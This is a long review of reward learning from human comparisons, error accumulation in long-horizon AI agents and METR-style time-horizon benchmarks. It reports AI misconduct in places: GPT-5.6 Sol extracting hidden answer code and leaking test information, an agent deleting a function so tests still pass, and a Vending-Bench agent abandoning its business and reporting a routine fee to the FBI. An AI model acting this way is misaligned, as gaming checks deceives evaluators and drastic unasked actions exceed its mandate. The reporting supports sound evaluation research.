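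In 1,080 trials in small grid worlds, the researchers compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in only 75 trials. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent did better from the total score of the best loop and whether the task was supposed to end. The scores were learned from comparisons generated by the regret formula, not by people.

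Knox and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning of ChatGPT and similar models in effect used the simpler approach of taking the highest-scoring action. Raters compared single replies, and training treated each reply as a complete task. If raters judge by regret, the score for a reply already includes its expected effect on the rest of the conversation, so scores don't need to be added up across replies. But the score's accuracy then depends on the rater's forecast. A rater who does not foresee that a piece of advice will do harm weeks later will give it a high score if it reads well.

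### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

The premise that a reward depends only on the current state and action can fail even when the judge knows everything. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, where the task is to use each action in exactly one state. This is like a decorator having to paint one room red and another blue, but being free to choose which room gets which colour.

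Suppose every choice of colour earns one point. To encourage different colours, the designer raises red in the first room and blue in the second to two points each. Red then blue now totals four. But blue then red, which is just as good, still totals two, while painting both rooms red totals three. No other choice of points works because, as in the promise-and-delivery example, the points for the second room cannot depend on the colour of the first.

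Abel and colleagues proved that changing how much the agent discounts later rewards does not help. They also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function for a task or shows that none exists. They applied it to random tasks in tiny worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable behaviours became more different from each other. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work to tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

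The usual response is to add memory to the state. If the description of the second room includes the colour of the first, the designer can give a point for a different colour and nothing for the same one, and the assumption holds again. But someone has to know what to remember, and each yes-or-no fact about the past doubles the number of states, so ten facts turn each state into 1,024. Keeping the entire history avoids the choice, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari reward model the last four observations. They suggested a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, for rewards that depend on everything the agent has observed.

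A language model that reads the whole conversation before each reply already has this kind of memory, unless software shortens the conversation, as happened with Yue's inbox. The judge needs it too, because a person who sees only the second room being painted blue cannot tell whether that is right, even if the reward model has a record of the first room.

A program can track what an agent has already done and use that record to judge excerpts. *RLAF* (2025) does this with an automaton, a simple machine that tracks which subtasks the agent has completed, and compares excerpts by their progress through the sequence of subtasks. Agents can learn tasks with a required order this way without any human comparisons. But someone has to specify the subtasks first, which is much easier for "fetch the key, then open the door" than for "keep this codebase workable".

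### Comparing whole runs and using hindsight

A judge comparing complete runs does not have to guess what happens next. If two runs start in the same state and nothing is random, V(start) is equal for both and no reward follows the end, so the partial-return and regret formulas give the same answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories partly because partial return does not match how people judge shorter segments.

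Comparing whole runs makes it harder to work out which steps were responsible for the result, a problem called *credit assignment*. A preference between two runs of 100 steps gives very little information about step 37. Rewards given only at the end of a run have the same drawback. Comparing whole runs also does not remove the other premises. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) compares whole runs in one setting, but its formula still adds up a reward for each state and action, so it could not express the decorator's task without added memory.

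Some methods collect more information from the rater or rely less on scores for single steps. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters give a reason for each choice, because many sets of step rewards can fit the same comparisons. *PAWS* (2026) trains the agent on scores for whole segments, since a model trained to compare segments can be unreliable about individual steps. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) drops the pairwise formula and scores each step by its similarity to a set of preferred trajectories. Its performance stayed stable when up to 20% of the labels were wrong.

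Judging a step by what followed it requires care, because a bad decision can turn out well by luck. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent choosing between a gamble, with a 10% chance of a good result and a 90% chance of a bad one, and a safe option that is better on average. In their small set of comparisons, three of the five gambles happen to end well. The usual formula gives the gamble part of the credit for each good ending, so training with it favours gambling.

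One proposed remedy is to learn a separate score for an action for each way the run might continue, then average these scores according to how often each continuation occurs in a large collection of unrated runs. Suppose a gamble ends well 10% of the time, scoring +1, and badly 90% of the time, scoring −1. Its average is −0.8, which is worse than a safe option scoring 0. This method works only if each ending is as common in the unrated runs as it is in practice. It would also miss consequences that appear after the recorded segments end.

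The best length for a clip depends on how well the judge can predict what comes after it. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, assume that people add the reward inside a clip to a guess about how the agent will do afterwards if it carries on as before. The error in estimating the agent's performance is then, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

L is the number of steps in a clip, N is the total number of steps the judge watches, and ν is the largest possible error in the judge's guess about the future. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes each later step count for less. Longer clips increase the first term, because the judge sees fewer clips in the same number of steps, but they shrink the second. With γ = 0.95, clips of 5 steps keep 81% of the judge's error and clips of 40 steps keep 14%, while the first term nearly triples. In tests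 with a simulated running robot, the best clip length grew with the number of steps the judge could watch, as the formula predicts. But the second term shrinks because of the discount, so the formula is little reassurance about a plan whose main benefit comes long after the clip.

Assmus and colleagues also compared their clip-based method with three methods that use whole trajectories. For two of these, the comparisons covered as many steps in total as the clip comparisons did, while the third used fewer comparisons. In all three simulated robots, clips of at least one length gave the best results on the longest runs. But a program made the comparisons, and its preferences between clips included the actual reward that each run collected after the clip ended, which a person watching the same clips would have had to guess.

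## Errors that accumulate along a task

A reward model that adds up scores treats the quality of a run as a sum, but when a task requires every step to succeed, the chances of success at each step multiply. If an agent gets each of n steps right independently with probability p, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes about half of its 69-step tasks (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). Raising that to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can complete about half the time, to 138 steps.

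### Small differences that multiply

A short test hardly distinguishes an agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps from one that makes them on 0.5%. In 200 separate steps, the first makes two mistakes on average and the second makes one, a difference that could easily be luck. On 138-step tasks where any mistake causes failure, the first succeeds 25% of the time and the second 50%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general rule. The number of steps at which an agent's success rate falls to s is

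n = ln(s) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% looks like slowing progress on a test of single steps, but each improvement doubles that length.

The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are independent, but the same accuracy per step can result from errors spread across runs in different ways. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on 69-step tasks completes 99% of them if 1% of its runs go wrong at every step and the rest are flawless. If instead no run contains more than one mistake, 69% of runs contain a mistake and 31% are flawless. A judge who reads single steps from different runs sees a 1% error rate in both cases. For this reason, and because agents sometimes recover from mistakes, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats pⁿ only as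 a baseline.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a continuous version of the formula, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task (measured by how long a person would need). Later analyses found that the failure rate falls as tasks get longer, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's conclusion that the rate is probably not constant. It also warns that results from different tasks cannot show what happens within one. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step of an easy task and a 10% chance at each step of a hard one, and half its tasks are easy. Its average chance of failing at the next step starts at 5.5% but is only 2.2% among runs still going after 20 steps, because most of the hard tasks have already failed. The rate within each task has not changed. Running the same task many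 times avoids this problem.

### Mistakes that make later ones likelier

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task so simple that even small models could do a single step. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

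Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate. The researchers also scored each turn by whether the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the runs went on.

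Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length had an effect of its own. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this second effect *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more. With a flawless history, the largest models stayed nearly perfect over 100 turns, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

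The exception was "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3 models in this mode were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Deleting older turns helped the other models, but this works only because each total depends only on the previous one. In Yue's inbox, by contrast, the software removed an instruction that still mattered. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because checking required another long calculation, which could also contain errors.

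The researchers also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This evidence is weaker because the same underlying confusion could cause each repetition, without the earlier ones contributing to the later ones. The experiment with replaced histories establishes cause and effect, but only for simple arithmetic.

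### More work, harder work and damaged work

A longer task offers more chances to fail, even if no part of it is difficult. It may also include harder stages, such as a security review rather than a typo correction. Or the agent's earlier steps may make later ones harder, for example by leaving the code in a bad state. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking the Residual* that a falling success rate does not show which of these causes are responsible.

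*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes. GPT-6 Astra's scores on scenes with 13 steps were about a fifth of its scores on short ones. This drop matters to anyone who wants to use the model for long scenes, but its cause is hard to infer from the scores, because a constant 85% chance of success per step would reduce success to about a fifth over ten steps.

Peng and colleagues also distinguish the amount of work in a task from its depth of dependency. The amount of work is the number of separately checkable stages that must succeed, and the depth is the number of stages in the longest chain where each builds on the one before. Renaming 100 unrelated variables is a lot of work with almost no depth. Changing a database's structure, then the storage code, then the interface, then the app that uses it involves only four stages, but each depends on the one before,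 so the depth is also four. A mistake in one renaming spoils only that renaming, while a mistake in the database structure can spoil every later stage. A judge can sample the renamings, like the translated product labels, but sampling is less reliable for the database task because a good change to the app may depend on a badly structured database.

The number of steps in the log measures neither property, because a single command can edit hundreds of files and an agent can spend fifty steps looking for one bug.

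### The horizon residual

To find out whether a long task adds any difficulty of its own, Peng and colleagues propose predicting the result from its stages. Testers prepare a checkpoint for each stage, with the earlier stages already complete, and measure how often the agent succeeds from there. If these success rates are q₁ to qₙ and every stage has to succeed in a fixed order, then

P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

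The *horizon residual* compares this prediction with the success rate in full runs:

Γ = ln[P(expected) / P(observed)]

Suppose an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time when tested separately. From these rates, we would expect it to complete all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of full runs. If it does so in only 10%, it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted, and the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A residual of zero would mean that the difficulty and number of the repairs explain the whole decline. The residual can also be negative, for example if the agent corrects its own mistakes during a full run.

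The residual can be divided among the stages by comparing each stage's checkpoint result with its success rate in full runs that reached it. If the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the shortfall is largest at the third. The first repair may still be the cause, if it did damage that only showed up at the third.

A positive residual does not identify the cause. The agent may have lost track of the goal, or its earlier edits may have damaged the code. To find out, researchers have to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the conversation while leaving the code unchanged. Peng and colleagues cite a set of long software tasks in which none of the 71 runs whose conversation was automatically shortened passed, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. Shortening may have caused the failures, or runs that were already going badly may have been more likely to grow long enough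 to need it.

The result also depends on the checkpoints. A checkpoint that reveals which file contains the bug makes the stage easier and inflates the prediction. Two reasonable sets of checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs, so Peng and colleagues recommend drawing a conclusion only when every reasonable set gives the same sign. Small samples add uncertainty. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, five of which succeed, their approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 2.3 nats, which means the separate tests could overstate the agent's success by a factor of 1.7 to 10.

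### Fixing bugs on top of earlier fixes

*CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's earlier edits affect its later work. It uses 100 chains of real bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python projects. Nearly every chain has three bugs, listed in the order developers fixed them, with some overlap in the code they affect. The researchers kept only chains in which a separate model could fix more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code, because a chain of very hard bugs would reveal little about the effect of earlier edits.

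The researchers tested seven models in three modes. In the first, they installed the developers' own fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent started on the next one, and agents fixed 58.9% of bugs. In the second, the agent worked on the code it had left behind, with a new conversation for each bug, and agents fixed 36.5%. In the third, the agent kept both the code and the conversation, and agents fixed 36.9%. The researchers ran each model with three ways of managing its conversation, and success per bug fell in all 21 combinations when the agent had to build on its own edits.

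The averages across the seven models show where the loss occurred:

| Bug's place in the chain | Correct code | Own earlier edits | Own edits and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Second | 63% | 35% | 35% |
| Third | 65% | 22% | 23% |

The agents' earlier edits are the remaining explanation for the decline once two others are ruled out. Later bugs were not harder, since agents fixed them more often than first bugs when the code was correct. More chances to fail can't explain the decline either, because each bug has its own score.

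Jin and colleagues describe two kinds of damage. In *overshoot*, the agent edits too much. The correct fix for one bug in Amaranth, a tool for designing computer chips, changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later bug involved two of those three files, and all eight of its tests failed. In *undershoot*, the agent edits too little. A fix in MONAI, a medical imaging library, required changes to five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report mentioned. A later test failed even though the agent had correctly changed the file that the later bug concerned.

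Where the researchers could trace a failure to one shared file, undershoot was about nine times as common as overshoot. Undershoot is also harder to see. For example, a judge who compares the MONAI patch with the bug report finds a change to each file mentioned and has no reason to look for the other three. Some omissions are not the agent's fault, because some later tests require things nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports.

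When agents could see the full conversation while working on each bug, they failed 663 times on second and third bugs. In 318 of these cases, the same model had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. Some of the 318 would probably have failed anyway, because an agent that fixes a bug once may not fix it the next time. The most common result, in 40% of the 318, was a new edit that broke something that had worked before.

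The decline is much smaller if only complete chains count. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains on correct code and in 17.0% on their own edits. Two of the 21 combinations completed more chains on their own edits. GPT-5.5 completed 25 rather than 23, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 rather than 19, both with software that summarised older parts of the conversation. Jin and colleagues suggest that a correct earlier fix can leave useful context for the next one, but a difference of one or two chains in a hundred could be chance.

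The small average decline also shows that the horizon residual can miss damage done after an early failure. Since the agents attempted each bug separately on correct code, the 20.0% serves as the predicted success rate for whole chains. The residual is then ln(20.0/17.0), or only about 0.16 nats, despite the large loss on individual bugs. An agent that fails the first bug has already failed the chain, so further damage does not affect the residual. Judging by the figures, most of the damage seems to have followed a failed fix. Testing each fix before starting the next would have caught many of these failures early.

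### Building features on the same code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer sequences of work. It divided the development of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones (9 to 23 per project), such as moving to a new version of a library. Each milestone starts from the developers' code in one version of the test, while in the other the agent builds on its own work throughout.

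The score combines *recall*, the share of required new tests that the agent's code passes, with *precision*, roughly the share of changed test results that improved, and is low if either is low. Leading agents scored above 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code, but the best score on continuous work was 38.03%, for Claude Opus 4.6. No agent fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate but broke more and more of what already worked.

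The high scores on separate milestones partly reflect how the researchers wrote the tasks. They ran a strong agent on each milestone separately and added missing details to the instructions until leading models typically reached 80% to 90%. They also replayed each sequence from start to finish to find gaps in the instructions, but did not report a similar target for full sequences. One early fault can also make an agent fail many milestones, because an unrepaired broken test can keep later milestones from counting as complete. As Peng and colleagues point out, the gap between 80% and 38% is not a horizon residual, because nobody has multiplied the separate results along the chains of dependent milestones.

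Some damage did not show up in the tests. One task in Nushell, a command-line program, was to report an error when someone used "break" outside a loop. The agent deleted the function that checked for loops and suppressed the error almost everywhere. The tests still passed because a fallback caught the case, but anyone who later needed the deleted function would have to rebuild it.

### The first mistake

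*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs on software, command-line and science tasks. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Shen and colleagues instead used their restart method to look for the step where the agent's chance of success dropped most.

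Agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs that contained a first mistake, and in 38.5% they never showed any sign of noticing it. Wrong steps also came in clusters:

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Command line | 5.3% | 58.1% |

The formula pⁿ assumes that the two figures in each row are equal. Earlier errors do not cause all of the difference between them, because a hard task or a weak agent can produce many consecutive wrong steps without one leading to the next. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the errors themselves.

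In 84.1% of failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct, so a judge who reads only the end will usually find nothing wrong. Even after reading the whole run, the best of six leading models found the exact first mistake in only 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed command-line runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it about half the time, which would be close enough to tell a person where to start reading. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point.

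Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model on labelled runs to judge each step. When this model chose among several attempts at each command-line task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6.

### Recovery

Agents can complete a task despite making a mistake. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task after a first mistake 72% of the time on software tasks, but only 19% of the time on command-line tasks. The overall recovery rate was low because command-line tasks made up almost three-quarters of all the runs.

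Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software agents often overlooked their mistakes, but a failing test revealed the problem and a passing test confirmed the repair. Command-line agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback on whether they had fixed it. Similarly, *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors but lost track of details when there was no error message.

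*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds recovery to the simple formula pⁿ. In its illustration, a sound run has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step. A run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing for good at each step, and some chance of recovering. About 11% of runs survive 100 steps if agents never recover, about 44% if they have a 10% chance of recovering at each step, and about 77% if that chance is 50%. The simple formula gives 5%. Sound runs go wrong at the same rate in all these cases, so a reader who sees a mistake in an excerpt that ends before any repair cannot tell how likely the agent is to recover.

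Small models rarely recover from their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B later repaired 18.74% of its wrong steps in tool-use tasks and corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that had any. Training can improve recovery. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trained a larger model on 8,577 examples of agents recovering from errors in computer tasks. Given three attempts at each task from a clean start, the model solved 24.5%, compared with 13.8% after the same amount of training on ordinary successful runs. Full recovery was still difficult when the model took over late in a faulty run. Planning ahead also helps. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from early errors, while agents that compared possible futures consistently recovered.

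Persistence can make results worse, because every attempted repair is another chance to make a mistake. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes failed runs on a simple web-scraping task. A persistent agent had often already written a working script when it noticed a small formatting problem, and in some runs it broke the script while trying to fix it.

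## Measuring agents on long tasks

When an excerpt is too short to judge an agent by, the most direct remedy is to give the agent the whole task and check the result. Testers then have to prepare long tasks, decide what counts as success and pay for enough runs to tell skill from luck. All of this gets harder as the tasks get longer.

### From human hours to a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, runs the best-known tests of this kind. It reports an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, and METR expanded the set to 228 in early 2026. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the result.

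In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes first paying skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. Each task typically has about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian's (2026) statistical re-analysis of METR's data.

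METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and runs the agent six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time t:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

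t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

Suppose β is 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours then has odds of 1 to 2 on four-hour tasks (a 33% chance), 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks (67%) and 4 to 1 on half-hour tasks (80%). Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. An agent with a 40-hour horizon might finish a 40-hour task in an afternoon, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems are independent, like the 10,000 translated product labels that a judge can sample.

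An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The position in November 2026

In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged the task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models scored lower on the new set and recent ones scored higher.

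On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

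The models did worse on two tasks that called for judgement. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. None was considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer immediately. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

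*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar weakness. It asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement of other researchers was 77%. With so few pairs, the model's result is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with expert forecasts and cannot show whether the researchers or the model correctly predicted which project would turn out better.

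### Too few long tasks

A horizon estimate needs some tasks the agent can do and some it cannot. Understanding AI points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's earlier set, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its ability.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimate for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The set contained 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and she reports that the model solved 14 at least sometimes and four reliably. A few extra successes or failures on tasks like these can move the estimate by many hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

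A small set of tasks also makes it easier for a developer to raise a model's score without improving the model generally. *How to game the METR plot* observes that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, and that there are public descriptions of the likely candidates for those tasks. A company could buy or generate training data that resembles them, though this does not show that any company has done so.

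### Uncertain human times

METR's enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the other 26. Measured times can also understate a task's length because they leave out failed attempts. If two people finish a task in six hours and two give up after ten, the recorded time is six hours, even though a typical member of the group would need longer.

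ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, because if every human time were too short by the same factor, every model's horizon would be too, and the growth rate would not change. A bias that increased with task length could change it. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times would understate how hard those tasks are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

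Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI systems in the data, which better predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

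The flat stretch affects older models most, since the latest ones are far beyond it. But it shows that tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI, so human time can't be assumed to predict difficulty for AI on tasks lasting weeks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the plot. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, recommends reading horizons as summaries of one benchmark. A horizon depends on which people were timed and which tasks were chosen.

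### A result that depends on how cheating is counted

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June, cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

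| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring the runs with cheating depends on an assumption about what would have happened without it. Counting the runs as failures treats the model as unable to solve those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh if it cheated because cheating was quicker. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding the answer key. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

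METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure is roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

Evaluators still need to look at the trajectory when a task is run to the end, because a program that checks only the final submission passes both an agent that solved the problem and one that copied the answer. METR searches for cheating with language models and keywords, and several people then review the flagged runs, so the time horizon METR measures also depends on how much cheating they find.

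### Horizons at work

Companies have begun to publish success rates from their own offices. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI followed this with a second report in November on where its agents' performance remains uneven. The share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention had risen since March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

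| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula gives rough horizons from these figures. If typical lengths for the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a large improvement, but 2.2 hours is far below the working week that METR reported for GPT-6 Astra.

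The calculated 80% horizon rose only slightly, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. The success rate rose more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length, and on a flat curve the 80% point is far below the 50% point. Two success rates are a weak basis for this calculation. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

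*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the 80% horizon to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. It compares METR-style horizons with OpenAI's internal data and with similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the same models, the METR-style horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the leading model of September 1, the METR-style horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

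Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR did not measure them, and any error in the conversion affects the ratio. His choice of the 80% point also widens the gap. At 50%, a working week of 40 hours is about 18 times the rough 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data. The gap is large at both points, and several differences between the two kinds of measurement could produce it.

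The definition of success is one. OpenAI's figures count only tasks completed without human help, but researchers who work beside an agent can correct it. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one intervention, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported. If assisted successes counted, the success rate in that band would more than double. (METR gives its agents no help either, but its tasks come with complete instructions, so they have less need of it.)

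METR and OpenAI also measure human hours differently. METR times people who have never seen the project, and it says its figures probably overstate how long an expert with the usual background knowledge would take. A repair that takes a newcomer eight hours might take a team member two, so it would count as an eight-hour task in METR's set and a two-hour task at OpenAI.

Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. When the kind of task matters this much, length predicts success less well, and the fitted curve becomes flatter. Real work also comes with vague requests, unwritten conventions and sometimes goals that nobody could achieve. METR's original paper rated its tasks for such "messiness", and Transformer's *Against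 the METR graph* points out that no model of the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are long out of date, but METR has since confirmed that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

A 40-hour horizon and a 12-minute horizon can both be accurate for similar models. The 40-hour figure is a better guide to well-specified work with an automatic check, while the 12-minute figure is a better guide to how much work a busy researcher can hand over with 80% confidence that it will be finished.

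### Businesses run by agents

In some long tests, the agent has to keep something going, so it cannot finish early. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs, models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. None of these jobs is difficult alone, but a full run can use more than 20 million tokens.

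The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In that run, the agent ordered goods and received a delivery date. On that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told its assistant to stock the machine, but the delivery was not due until later in the day, so the restocking failed. The agent wrongly concluded that the business had failed and decided to close it, which the simulation did not allow. When the daily $2 charge continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a crime.

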